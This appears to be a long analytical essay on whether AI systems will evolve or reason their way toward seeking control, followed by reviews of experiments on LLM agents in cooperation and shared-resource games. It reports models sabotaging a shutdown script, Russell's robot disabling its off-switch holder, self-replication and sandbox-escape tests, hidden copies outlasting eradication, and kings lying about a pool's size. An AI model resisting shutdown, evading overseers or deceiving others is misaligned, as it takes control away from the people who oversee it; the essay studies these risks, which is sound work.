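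Computer scientists have watched the second kind on a small scale. In Tierra, a simulated world that its makers kept isolated, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such worlds produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception, though no one had intended them to.

Boudry denies that current AI development is close to this. One of the PNAS paper's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result. Agents that do well on the tests produce more offspring. But people chose the tests, so Boudry considers the process breeding.

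Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think even breeding may fail to keep AI under control. Farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect the farmers' control over reproduction, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the worry that more intelligent systems will be better able to deceive people and escape. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than the best humans and are no harder to control than before.

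His example supports the view that greater skill doesn't create a wish to escape. It is less reassuring about control, because a chess program can only choose moves. An LLM agent with an email account and a budget can use greater skill in many other ways, including to evade its overseers if it ever has a reason to.

The two sides also disagree about how much it matters that AI has many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and some users may select for addictiveness or for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan and produced great variety, not one dominant type. He compares addictive AI to cigarettes, which do serious harm because of what their makers want. Distinguishing the makers' aims from any aims of the product itself is useful for preventing harm, since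 a cigarette doesn't evade regulation by itself.

Both sides agree that feral AI would be hard to eliminate, because attempts to wipe it out would favor the copies best able to survive them, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose one in 10,000 copies of an escaped program is good at hiding. Each attempt to wipe out the program deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and the survivors of both kinds then multiply at the same rate. Hidden copies make up about 5% of the population after one attempt and about 96% after two.

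Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. He says parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, although he grants that people hunted several large animals to extinction. But the survival of the host species is a low standard, because a parasite could meet it while killing a third of its hosts.

### The authors' answer to Boudry

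PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. For example, a system that fails catastrophically once in every 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests. If people then used it a million times, it would fail about 1,000 times.

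Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers. In one, by Pan and colleagues (2025), 11 of 32 systems replicated. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but they think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. For selection to take over, copies would also have to survive outside the test, pass on their differences and keep reproducing without help.

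They invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can do harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. On testing, he notes that farmers bred animals for millennia without understanding genes. However, the damage a badly bred animal could do was limited.

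They disagree more about how likely AI systems are to seek control than about policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) add that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

### Control as a means to other ends

Even without selection, an AI might seek control for the instrumental reasons that Omohundro and Bostrom give. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI would have a strong tendency to preserve itself unless its designers explicitly built it not to. Bostrom's wider thesis, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would adopt the same means. His list of these means includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better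 technology and acquiring resources.

Keeping one's goals unchanged is the least obvious item on the list. Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove theorems, and its owner plans to retrain it to write advertisements. The retraining would be bad by the standard of the AI's present goal because it would lead to fewer proofs. The AI would therefore have a reason to prevent it, even if it didn't value survival for its own sake.

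In an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the argument with a simple mathematical model of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot can first press a button that disables the person.

Suppose coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the chance that the person switches it off is p. The robot's expected value is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables the person. Disabling the person is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million. This holds even if the robot has no fear of death or wish for power.

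LeCun accepts the logic but thinks only foolish designers would build such a robot. He expects designers to add a safeguard to its objective, as car makers include brakes, and to revise the objective if problems appeared. He adds that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee, that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a specialised machine could defeat a rogue one. Zador points out that attacking people is risky because they or their defensive robots may retaliate.

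The same model can include their objections. If the objective subtracts c for harming a person, the robot does harm only when p is greater than c, so when p is 0.001, a penalty of 0.01 is enough to prevent it. Zador's risk of retaliation works in much the same way, since the robot gains nothing by attacking if retaliation is likelier to stop it than the person was. These numbers give some support to LeCun's claim that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, because an instrumental goal is worth only what it adds to the final goal, which here is 0.001 of the value of a cup of coffee.

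The gain is larger if the robot expects the person to switch it off. At p = 0.5, a penalty of 0.01 is no longer enough to restrain it. A penalty for harming people also doesn't stop the robot from using other methods, such as locking the door. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

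LeCun's point about delivery also applies only to tasks that end. One participant in the exchange gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Such an AI would never reach a point where being switched off made no difference.

Facebook once ranked content to maximize clicks and later stopped. LeCun, whose employer ran Facebook, presents this as proof that people can correct a bad objective, while Russell presents it as proof that capable people put bad objectives into powerful systems. Both are right about the case, but the ranking software could not resist the correction.

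The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, suggested that the two sides might disagree partly over how much risk is acceptable. LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of getting an AI's values right, but Russell would not with human survival at stake.

Russell's solution is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −2. Going ahead is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average. If the robot lets the owner stop bad plans, the average rises to 0.7, because the plan goes ahead only when it is good. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. It loses that reason if it becomes certain of its own judgment or expects the owner to make poor decisions.

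### Whether most goals favour gaining power

Money is useful for many purposes, but a particular agent might still have no reason to rob a bank. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined this gap in *Instrumental Divergence* by asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if chance had set its basic desires. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, protect its desires from change and keep more choices open for later. He found no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

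Two examples show why the results differ. Suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a 75% chance of preferring to stay on. Now suppose it makes a single choice between robbing a bank and not robbing it, each with one outcome. If its desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either option, because those desires can be about anything, including whether robberies occur. Money makes robbery attractive only if the agent wants something that money buys and doesn't object to the robbery itself.

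Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that developers don't choose goals at random. Developers want AI that can run businesses and carry out long research projects, and computing power and uninterrupted operation help with both. But they also train AI not to steal or evade oversight. People who expect AI to seek control therefore have to show that its goals will be ambitious and that its training will leave loopholes that help it reach them. Their opponents have to show that the safeguards will still hold when an AI finds methods nobody thought of.

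Boudry doubts that AI systems have goals in the relevant sense. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and serve a lasting self, whereas AI systems, in his view, have narrow targets that depend on context and do nothing until somebody gives them a task. This describes a chatbot well but is less convincing for an LLM agent that works on one assignment for hours, because even a target that lasts only as long as the assignment can give the agent a reason to avoid interruption.

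### Tests of whether models resist being switched off

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran an experiment much like Russell's example. Its researchers gave language models simple maths problems on a computer, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The models could alter the file that carried out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the file in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

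Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous because they also told the model to finish the problems. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. Palisade Research then tested more models and reported that some still sometimes interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, at rates of up to 97% in some conditions.

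These results fit Russell's argument better than they fit a survival instinct, since the models seem to have been finishing a task. They also support LeCun's point that a clear safeguard can make a large difference, but they don't show that it always works. The experiments tested only whether models keep themselves running, which is a much smaller step than gathering resources or influence.

Boudry attributes apparent deception and blackmail by language models largely to their habit of continuing a story. On this view, a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write. The explanation fits less well when the model is given a set of maths problems, although a warning about a shutdown might be enough to prompt such a story. If a model can act, the damage it does is real whether or not it is playing a part. One reader answered Boudry by pointing to the OpenAI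 agents that broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the company Hugging Face.

### Displacing others without wanting to rule them

An AI could push people aside without seeking rank or even recognising them as rivals. By Hendrycks's definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is often behaving selfishly, even though it does not intend to. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that because AI systems and people rely on some of the same resources, a program that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert some that people need to live. The program would not have to be more intelligent than people to do this, just as the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence.

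Even if LeCun and Zador are right that AI will have no drive to dominate, people could therefore still lose their land or electricity to it. Engineers who dam a river to supply a city flood a valley because they want the water, not because they want to dominate the families who live there. The families' homes are safe only if the engineers count losing them as a harm or if somebody can make the engineers build elsewhere.

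## Experiments: AI agents in repeated cooperation games

Shutdown tests show how a model treats its overseers. To learn how AI agents treat one another, researchers have had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and similar games against other models, copies of themselves and simple programs.

### Strategies that compete to be copied

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated game, because earlier research had found language models unreliable at choosing one move at a time. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in ordinary language, and a model then turned them into programs.

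The programs competed in a simulated population. Each agent had one of the three attitudes, and for each match it drew a strategy at random from those written with that attitude. The population changed through a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a population of fixed size. At each step one agent copied itself, with higher scorers more likely to do so, and the copy replaced an agent picked at random. This continued until every agent had the same attitude.

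Luck strongly affects the outcome in a population of only 12 agents. If all three attitudes scored equally well, each one's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. An attitude that began with 4 of the 12 agents would win 33% of the time, and one that began with 8 would win 67% of the time. Scores matter only to the extent that the results differ from these figures.

When the prompt described the game directly, aggression took over from an even start in 14% of runs with ChatGPT-4o's strategies and 4% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, both well below 33%.

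### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude for each of three kinds of prompt. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the population had 12 agents, and each condition had 500 runs. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, to represent mistakes.

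The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt, which describes the game directly.

| Starting population | Errors | Aggression expected by chance | Aggression takes over | Cooperation takes over | Neutral takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | None | 33% | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| 4 of each attitude | 10% | 33% | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | None | 67% | 12% | 47% | 41% |
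| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 67% | 60% | 23% | 17% |

In games without errors, aggressive strategies did badly because the cooperative ones retaliated. Cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in 99% of rounds but with aggressive strategies in only about 30%. As a result, when an aggressive agent met a cooperative one, both averaged about 1.89 points a round. Two cooperative agents averaged 2.98, and two aggressive ones only 1.00. If every agent plays every other in an evenly mixed population, a cooperative agent averages about 2.59 and an aggressive one about 1.64. Tit-for-tat players outscore constant defectors for the same reason.

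Errors weaken this advantage, since an agent that retaliates will also retaliate against accidents. In the last row, aggression won 60% of the runs, mainly because it started with two thirds of the agents. If scores had no effect, it would have won about 67%. The sampling error is only about 2 percentage points, so the scores still counted slightly against aggression, but the cooperative agents' advantage had become too small to make up for starting as a minority.

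The other models followed a similar pattern. With an even start and no errors, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutrality narrowly led in the other two. Neutral strategies cooperated with cooperative ones nearly all the time, so it matters little which of the two wins. With errors and an aggressive majority, aggression won from 52% of runs (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 77% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). It won more often than the 67% expected by chance in only three of the twelve combinations, all with Google's models.

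### When "aggressive" strategies cooperate

Aggression might lose here only because language models write poor aggressive strategies. To test this, one of the prompts has each model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewriting raised aggression's wins from 2% to 23% with an even start and no errors, and from 12% to 59% with an aggressive majority at the start. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that developers who use this technique to improve their agents' strategies may make aggression more successful.

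But the rewritten strategies were much less aggressive. Before rewriting, Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated 56 percentage points less often than its cooperative ones. Afterwards the gap was 16 points, and two aggressive agents averaged 2.43 against each other instead of 1.00. With these payoffs, that average requires them to cooperate in nearly half of their moves. Claude improved its aggressive strategies largely by making them cooperate, so the result supports the cooperation claim better than you would expect from the label "aggressive".

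Comparisons between companies are less reliable because each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so a difference between Google's and OpenAI's results could come partly from programming skill. To remove this problem, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to write the code for strategies from four Chinese laboratories' models. In runs without errors and with an even start, aggression won 1% of the time for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 8% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average is 5%, the same as for the four Western models, so the weakness of aggression isn't peculiar to how American companies train their models.

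The same study shows that a good result may not hold once moves can go wrong. With Qwen3-Max's strategies, aggression's wins rose from 1% to 44%, the highest of the four. Some of the smaller results also depend on which model writes the code. Cooperation was the most frequent winner in six of the twelve combinations, but in nine after a different model rewrote about a tenth of the programs. Most of those cases were close contests between cooperation and neutrality.

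### Models that choose each move

A model may play differently from the strategy it writes in advance. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in 51,906 trials, asking for a decision in every round. The models behaved alike in games of pure competition or coordination, such as auctions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of prisoner's dilemmas played once.

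Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this information. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so that round separates agents that cooperate to avoid retaliation from agents that cooperate for other reasons. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, then not once in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10% to 20% for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

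Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but grants that it may not have considered that defection in the last round can't be punished. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour has clearer implications. Its cooperation in the first nine rounds gave no warning that it would defect in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. An AI so powerful that people could never punish it would always be in that position.

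The average cooperation rates depend on the partner. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected, so its average would have been much lower with harsher partners. The most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, with one trial for each pairing. The cheaper models also played one another. The highest and lowest rates therefore come from different sets of partners, but the gap between them is real, since GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

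Newer models did not consistently cooperate more than older ones, though we would expect them to if greater intelligence made models cooperative. Cooperation rose among Google's models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. It fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%.

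Knowing only which company made a model also doesn't help much in predicting how cooperative it will be. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which the chance that a game would end varied. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, they found Google's models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative, which matches the results of the Moran experiment. But in Affonso's data, Google's newest models were far more cooperative than OpenAI's smallest ones.

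### Large groups

Two players can reward and punish each other directly. This is much harder in a public-goods game, where each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among everyone. In a group of four, each player ends up with 2 if all contribute and 1 if none do. But a contributor in that group gets back only half of their own unit, and in a group of 64 only about 0.03 of it. Whatever the group's size, a member who keeps the unit scores exactly 1 more than a member who contributes, and a member who stops contributing in protest hurts the other contributors as much as the free-riders.

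In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this game and two others with groups of up to 256 agents. Six models each wrote 512 strategies for an "exploitative" player and 512 for a "collective" one. The researchers warn in the abstract of the paper's February 2026 version that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for society than older ones when agents put their own gain first.

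The evidence for this warning is mixed. Groups using only Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies got the lowest possible score in the public-goods game, because nobody contributed. In another game, the older Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B did better than newer models when exploitative strategies were in the majority. But Mistral's strategies were almost the same whichever attitude the prompt specified, so its groups did better partly because it failed to follow the instruction to exploit. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed both instructions well. When every prompt specified a collective attitude, it was the only model to reach the best possible outcome in that second game at every group size. The results suggest that newer models carry out either instruction more effectively, which is a danger if most users ask their agents to exploit others.

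Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each choosing a model and an attitude, to see which choices would spread. After every agent had played four games, the 64 most successful users kept their choices and the rest copied other users, favouring those who earned more. Each copier then had a 10% chance of switching to a different choice. In the public-goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the exploitative attitude came out ahead in all 100 simulations, in groups of four and of 64. Groups of four then achieved only 20% of the possible gain from cooperating, and groups of 64 only 12%.

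The collective attitude won in one setting, a game in which groups of four shared a stock that heavy use depletes. Willis and colleagues attribute this partly to selection between groups. If half the users choose the collective attitude, the chance that a group of four consists entirely of collective agents is one in 16. Such groups do very well, and others copy them. With groups of 64, that chance is about one in 18 quintillion, and exploitation won every time.

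### Paying to prevent a disaster

Models can also cooperate when it helps nobody. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a game modelled on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

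A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps all 40 units with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.9 that averages 4 units, so the group should pay. At p = 0.1 it averages 36, so a group that cares only about average winnings should take the risk. The two options are equal at p = 0.5. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games when p was 0.9 and in none when p was 0.1.

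The language models barely responded to the risk. When playing with copies of themselves, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each paid about a fair share at every risk above zero, and Grok 4.20 usually paid far more. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid at zero risk, which extreme caution doesn't explain as it might at low risk, because a payment then protects nobody and only makes the player poorer.

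The models' beliefs about the game don't explain this. When Huynh and colleagues asked which option was worth more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but they kept paying about the same amount. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered had more effect. At zero risk, Claude's average payment fell from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4, but both still paid about 20 at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, when told this, paid little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

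A fixed habit can also make a group narrowly miss its target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups raised 108 of the 120 units they needed. One such player was often enough to make a group of otherwise reliable players miss the target. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it when playing with copies of itself, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

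Huynh and colleagues then simulated which model would spread if agents copied those who earned more. With a population of six, so that everyone was in the same group, Qwen3-235B won because it paid least relative to the others. At p = 0.9, this selection lowered the success rate to 47%, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. With a population of 30 in randomly mixed groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite won at moderate and high risk.

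A simplified case shows why. Suppose five players pay 20 each and a sixth skips the last payment, so the fund stops at 118 and misses the target. At p = 0.9 the sixth player expects 2.2 units and the other five expect 2, so in a population of six the player who caused the failure looks the most successful. If the population also includes 24 fair payers in groups that reach the target, each of those 24 keeps 20. All 29 fair payers then average about 16.9, and hardly anyone would copy the player with 2.2. Extorters likewise did best in very small populations.

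### Why the results conflict

Zúñiga Bolívar found that cooperation usually survived selection among newer models, while Willis, Zhao and colleagues found that exploitation usually won. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the way agents copy success explains the difference. Both may contribute, but the number of players in each game probably matters more. His agents met in pairs for 1,000 rounds, which gave a cooperative strategy plenty of time to identify an aggressor and withhold cooperation only from it. In the public-goods game, a free-rider shares the pot with everyone else, and play ends after 20 rounds.

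Group size and population size are also easy to confuse. Willis and colleagues mention larger populations in their abstract, but in their simulations of copying they kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups from four to 64, which made exploitation more successful. Huynh and colleagues kept the groups at six and enlarged the population, which helped the fair payers. These results are compatible because free-riders are harder to punish in large groups, while a large population makes it easier to see that other groups are doing better.

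The rules for copying also affect the results. In the Moran process, a population that has lost its last aggressive agent never gets another. In the simulation with 512 users, some copiers switch at random in every generation, so new exploiters keep appearing and cooperators have to withstand them.

A model that writes a strategy also fixes it before the match instead of choosing each move during play, and here the prompt told the model how aggressive to be. These experiments measure how well a model's cooperative strategies do against its aggressive ones, while Affonso's measure how often a model cooperates without such an instruction. A model could write excellent cooperative strategies on request and still defect whenever it chooses its own moves.

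### What the games can show about advanced AI

It is hard to infer a stable attitude to cooperation from how models play these games. Nothing real is at stake for them, and they seem to react to the payoff numbers in ways that no account of their interests would predict. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the incentives. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested ten multipliers, from 0.01 to 1,000, in 10,000 games with five models. Cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on whether the prompt was in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt said "You are selfish" than if it said "You are cooperative".

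The models' training data also includes writing about the prisoner's dilemma. Textbooks, popular articles and discussions of Axelrod's tournaments praise tit-for-tat, so a model may repeat this well-known answer instead of reasoning about the game. One of Zúñiga Bolívar's prompts partly tests for this by disguising the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation. From an even start without errors, aggression won more often with the disguised prompt for all eight models in his two studies. The rate rose from 2% to 24% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2% to 18% with Kimi K2.5. This is consistent with the models cooperating partly because they recognise the game, but having to translate the story back into the game may also have weakened some of the strategies.

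Training probably explains much of the remaining cooperation. Developers reward models for being helpful and fair, and a model that pays into a fund when there is no risk looks more like it is doing its share out of habit than pursuing an advantage. Huynh and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but add that an equal split may just be the most obvious answer. Models that are all good at competitive games also differ widely in how much they cooperate, which suggests that training matters. If strategic reasoning alone produced cooperation, equally able models should cooperate at similar rates.

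This makes the experiments weak evidence about whether intelligence leads to cooperation, but it is partly good news for safety. A trained habit of cooperating might last after the strategic reasons for it run out. Claude, for example, still cooperated in the final round more than half the time. But such a habit can also disappear in the next version of a model, as happened with OpenAI's small models.

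The games also leave out the difference in power that matters most for people. In the prisoner's dilemmas, public-goods games and collective-risk games, every player has the same moves and the same power to hurt the others. Affonso's 38 games include the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say, but dividing an imaginary sum is very different from deciding whether to take somebody's land. A more direct test would have two models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and gradually reduce what one of them can lose when the other retaliates. Once that loss fell to 2 points a round, the level at which Ann had no reason left to cooperate with Ben, any remaining cooperation would have to come from something other than the threat of retaliation.

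## Experiments: AI agents sharing a resource that can run out

A fishery, unlike most of the games described so far, involves a resource that can grow back. The fish left in the water breed, so a group that takes too much this month has less to take next month. Even selfish users then have a reason to hold back, as long as they expect the others to do the same.

### Fishing a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later studies build on. Five LLM agents running on the same model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how many tons to catch. The simulation removes all the catches at once and shows the agents how much each one took. The agents then discuss the results in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to the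 limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months.

Suppose the lake is full. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain, and the lake is full again the next month. If each catches 15, the 25 tons left grow back to only 50, which is too little for everyone to catch 15 again. If each catches 20, the lake is empty after one month.

Most models of the time destroyed the shared resource. Piatti and colleagues also ran the same game with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Eight of the 13 models in their main results destroyed the resource in every run. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained it for 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs.

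Poor foresight explains much of this. When a model had to choose a catch without discussion, it chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Adding a warning to the prompt about how much each agent could take without shrinking the stock extended average survival by four months. The agents also usually used their conversations to agree on a limit, and overuse rose by about 22% when the researchers removed the conversations.

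Agreements of this kind were fragile. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle down for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others objected.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for 12 months in every run. GPT-4o-mini's agents caught 20 tons each in the first month, which emptied the lake before their first conversation.

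GPT-4o-mini did better when a single agent running it fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. It overfished in the first month but agreed to a lower limit when the others proposed one, and the lake survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, the lake lasted the year in only one run of three, and with three of them it never did. The number of overfishing agents matters because they all make their first catch before they talk. If one agent takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each, the stock recovers to 80 tons, but if three take 20 each and two take 10 each, it recovers to only 40.

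### One agent with the power to take everything

All the agents in GovSim have equal rights. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, compared groups of equals with groups in which one agent has more power, following an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people in 2011. Four agents running on the same model share a pool worth $120. What they leave doubles each month, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The agents can't talk. Each month an agent scores a third of what it takes plus a quarter of whatever is left in the pool after everyone has taken. There are four conditions:

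- **Equals.** All four choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and chooses last, also with a limit of $30.
- **King.** Three peasants choose first, with a limit of $30 each. The king then takes as much of the remainder as it likes.
- **King who can lie.** The king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and the announcement need not be true.

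Borah ran each condition five times with each of eleven models. The table gives the number of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
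| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All models (of 55)** | **52** | **36** | **15** | **7** |

Some of the large apparent improvement since 2024 in the first column must come from the game. GPT-4o-mini, which emptied the lake in a month in GovSim, never failed among equals in Borah's game. Borah's rules reward agents for what stays in the pool, whereas GovSim rewards them only for what they catch.

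Equality clearly did better than a king with no limit. The reason is less obvious, because taking everything was bad for the king too. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. A king that takes it all scores 28 this month and nothing afterwards. A king that takes only $24 scores 23 this month (8 for the $24 and 15 for its share of the $60 left), and the pool is full again next month. After two months, the king that takes $24 each time has scored 46, compared with 28 for the king that took everything.

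The kings that ruined the pool therefore harmed even their own interests, although the models could usually identify the sustainable choice. On a separate test, all six models that Borah examined chose the sustainable strategy over immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in every question of another test, yet its kings took about 96% of what the peasants had left. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it gives the formula for one month's score but no goal for the whole year, and a king maximises one month's score by taking everything.

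Some powerful agents protected the group. With Gemini-3.1-Flash, the peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest every month, and the kings took little enough to let the pool refill. Its kings took an average of 15% of what the peasants left, compared with 30% for GPT-4o's. The Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B kings, by contrast, took everything in the first month.

GPT-4o held back at least partly so that there would be more to take later. Its kings took modest amounts for eleven months and then about $75 in the twelfth. One explained that in the final month "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". The peasants reasoned the same way. Gemini 3 Pro likewise stopped cooperating in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when nobody could retaliate.

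Limiting what the top agent could take made a large difference. GPT-5's groups failed in every run under a king and survived in every run under a boss. The boss still took about $30 a month, while the workers took about $9 each. At those rates the boss scores about 26 a month and each worker about 19, which is slightly less than the 20 each agent would score if all four took $15.

In the six models that Borah analysed, kings' lies about the size of the pool made no detectable difference to how long it survived, but they left the peasants with a smaller share of the proceeds. Kings misstated the size in 108 of 115 months, usually announcing less than was there so that the peasants would take less. The prompt had told them that the announcement didn't have to match the truth, so the rate is weak evidence of how often they would lie without being told they could.

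Borah also tested whether the models were imitating stories about greedy kings. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no real difference to how GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini behaved, which suggests they responded to the rules of the game.

Human kings in the 2011 experiment took $18.16 on average, and GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 in their first month. This comparison makes the models look better than they should, because the people played only one round, while GPT-4o's kings had eleven more months of harvests to protect. A selfish human king would have taken everything left, which was always at least $30 because of the limits on the peasants.

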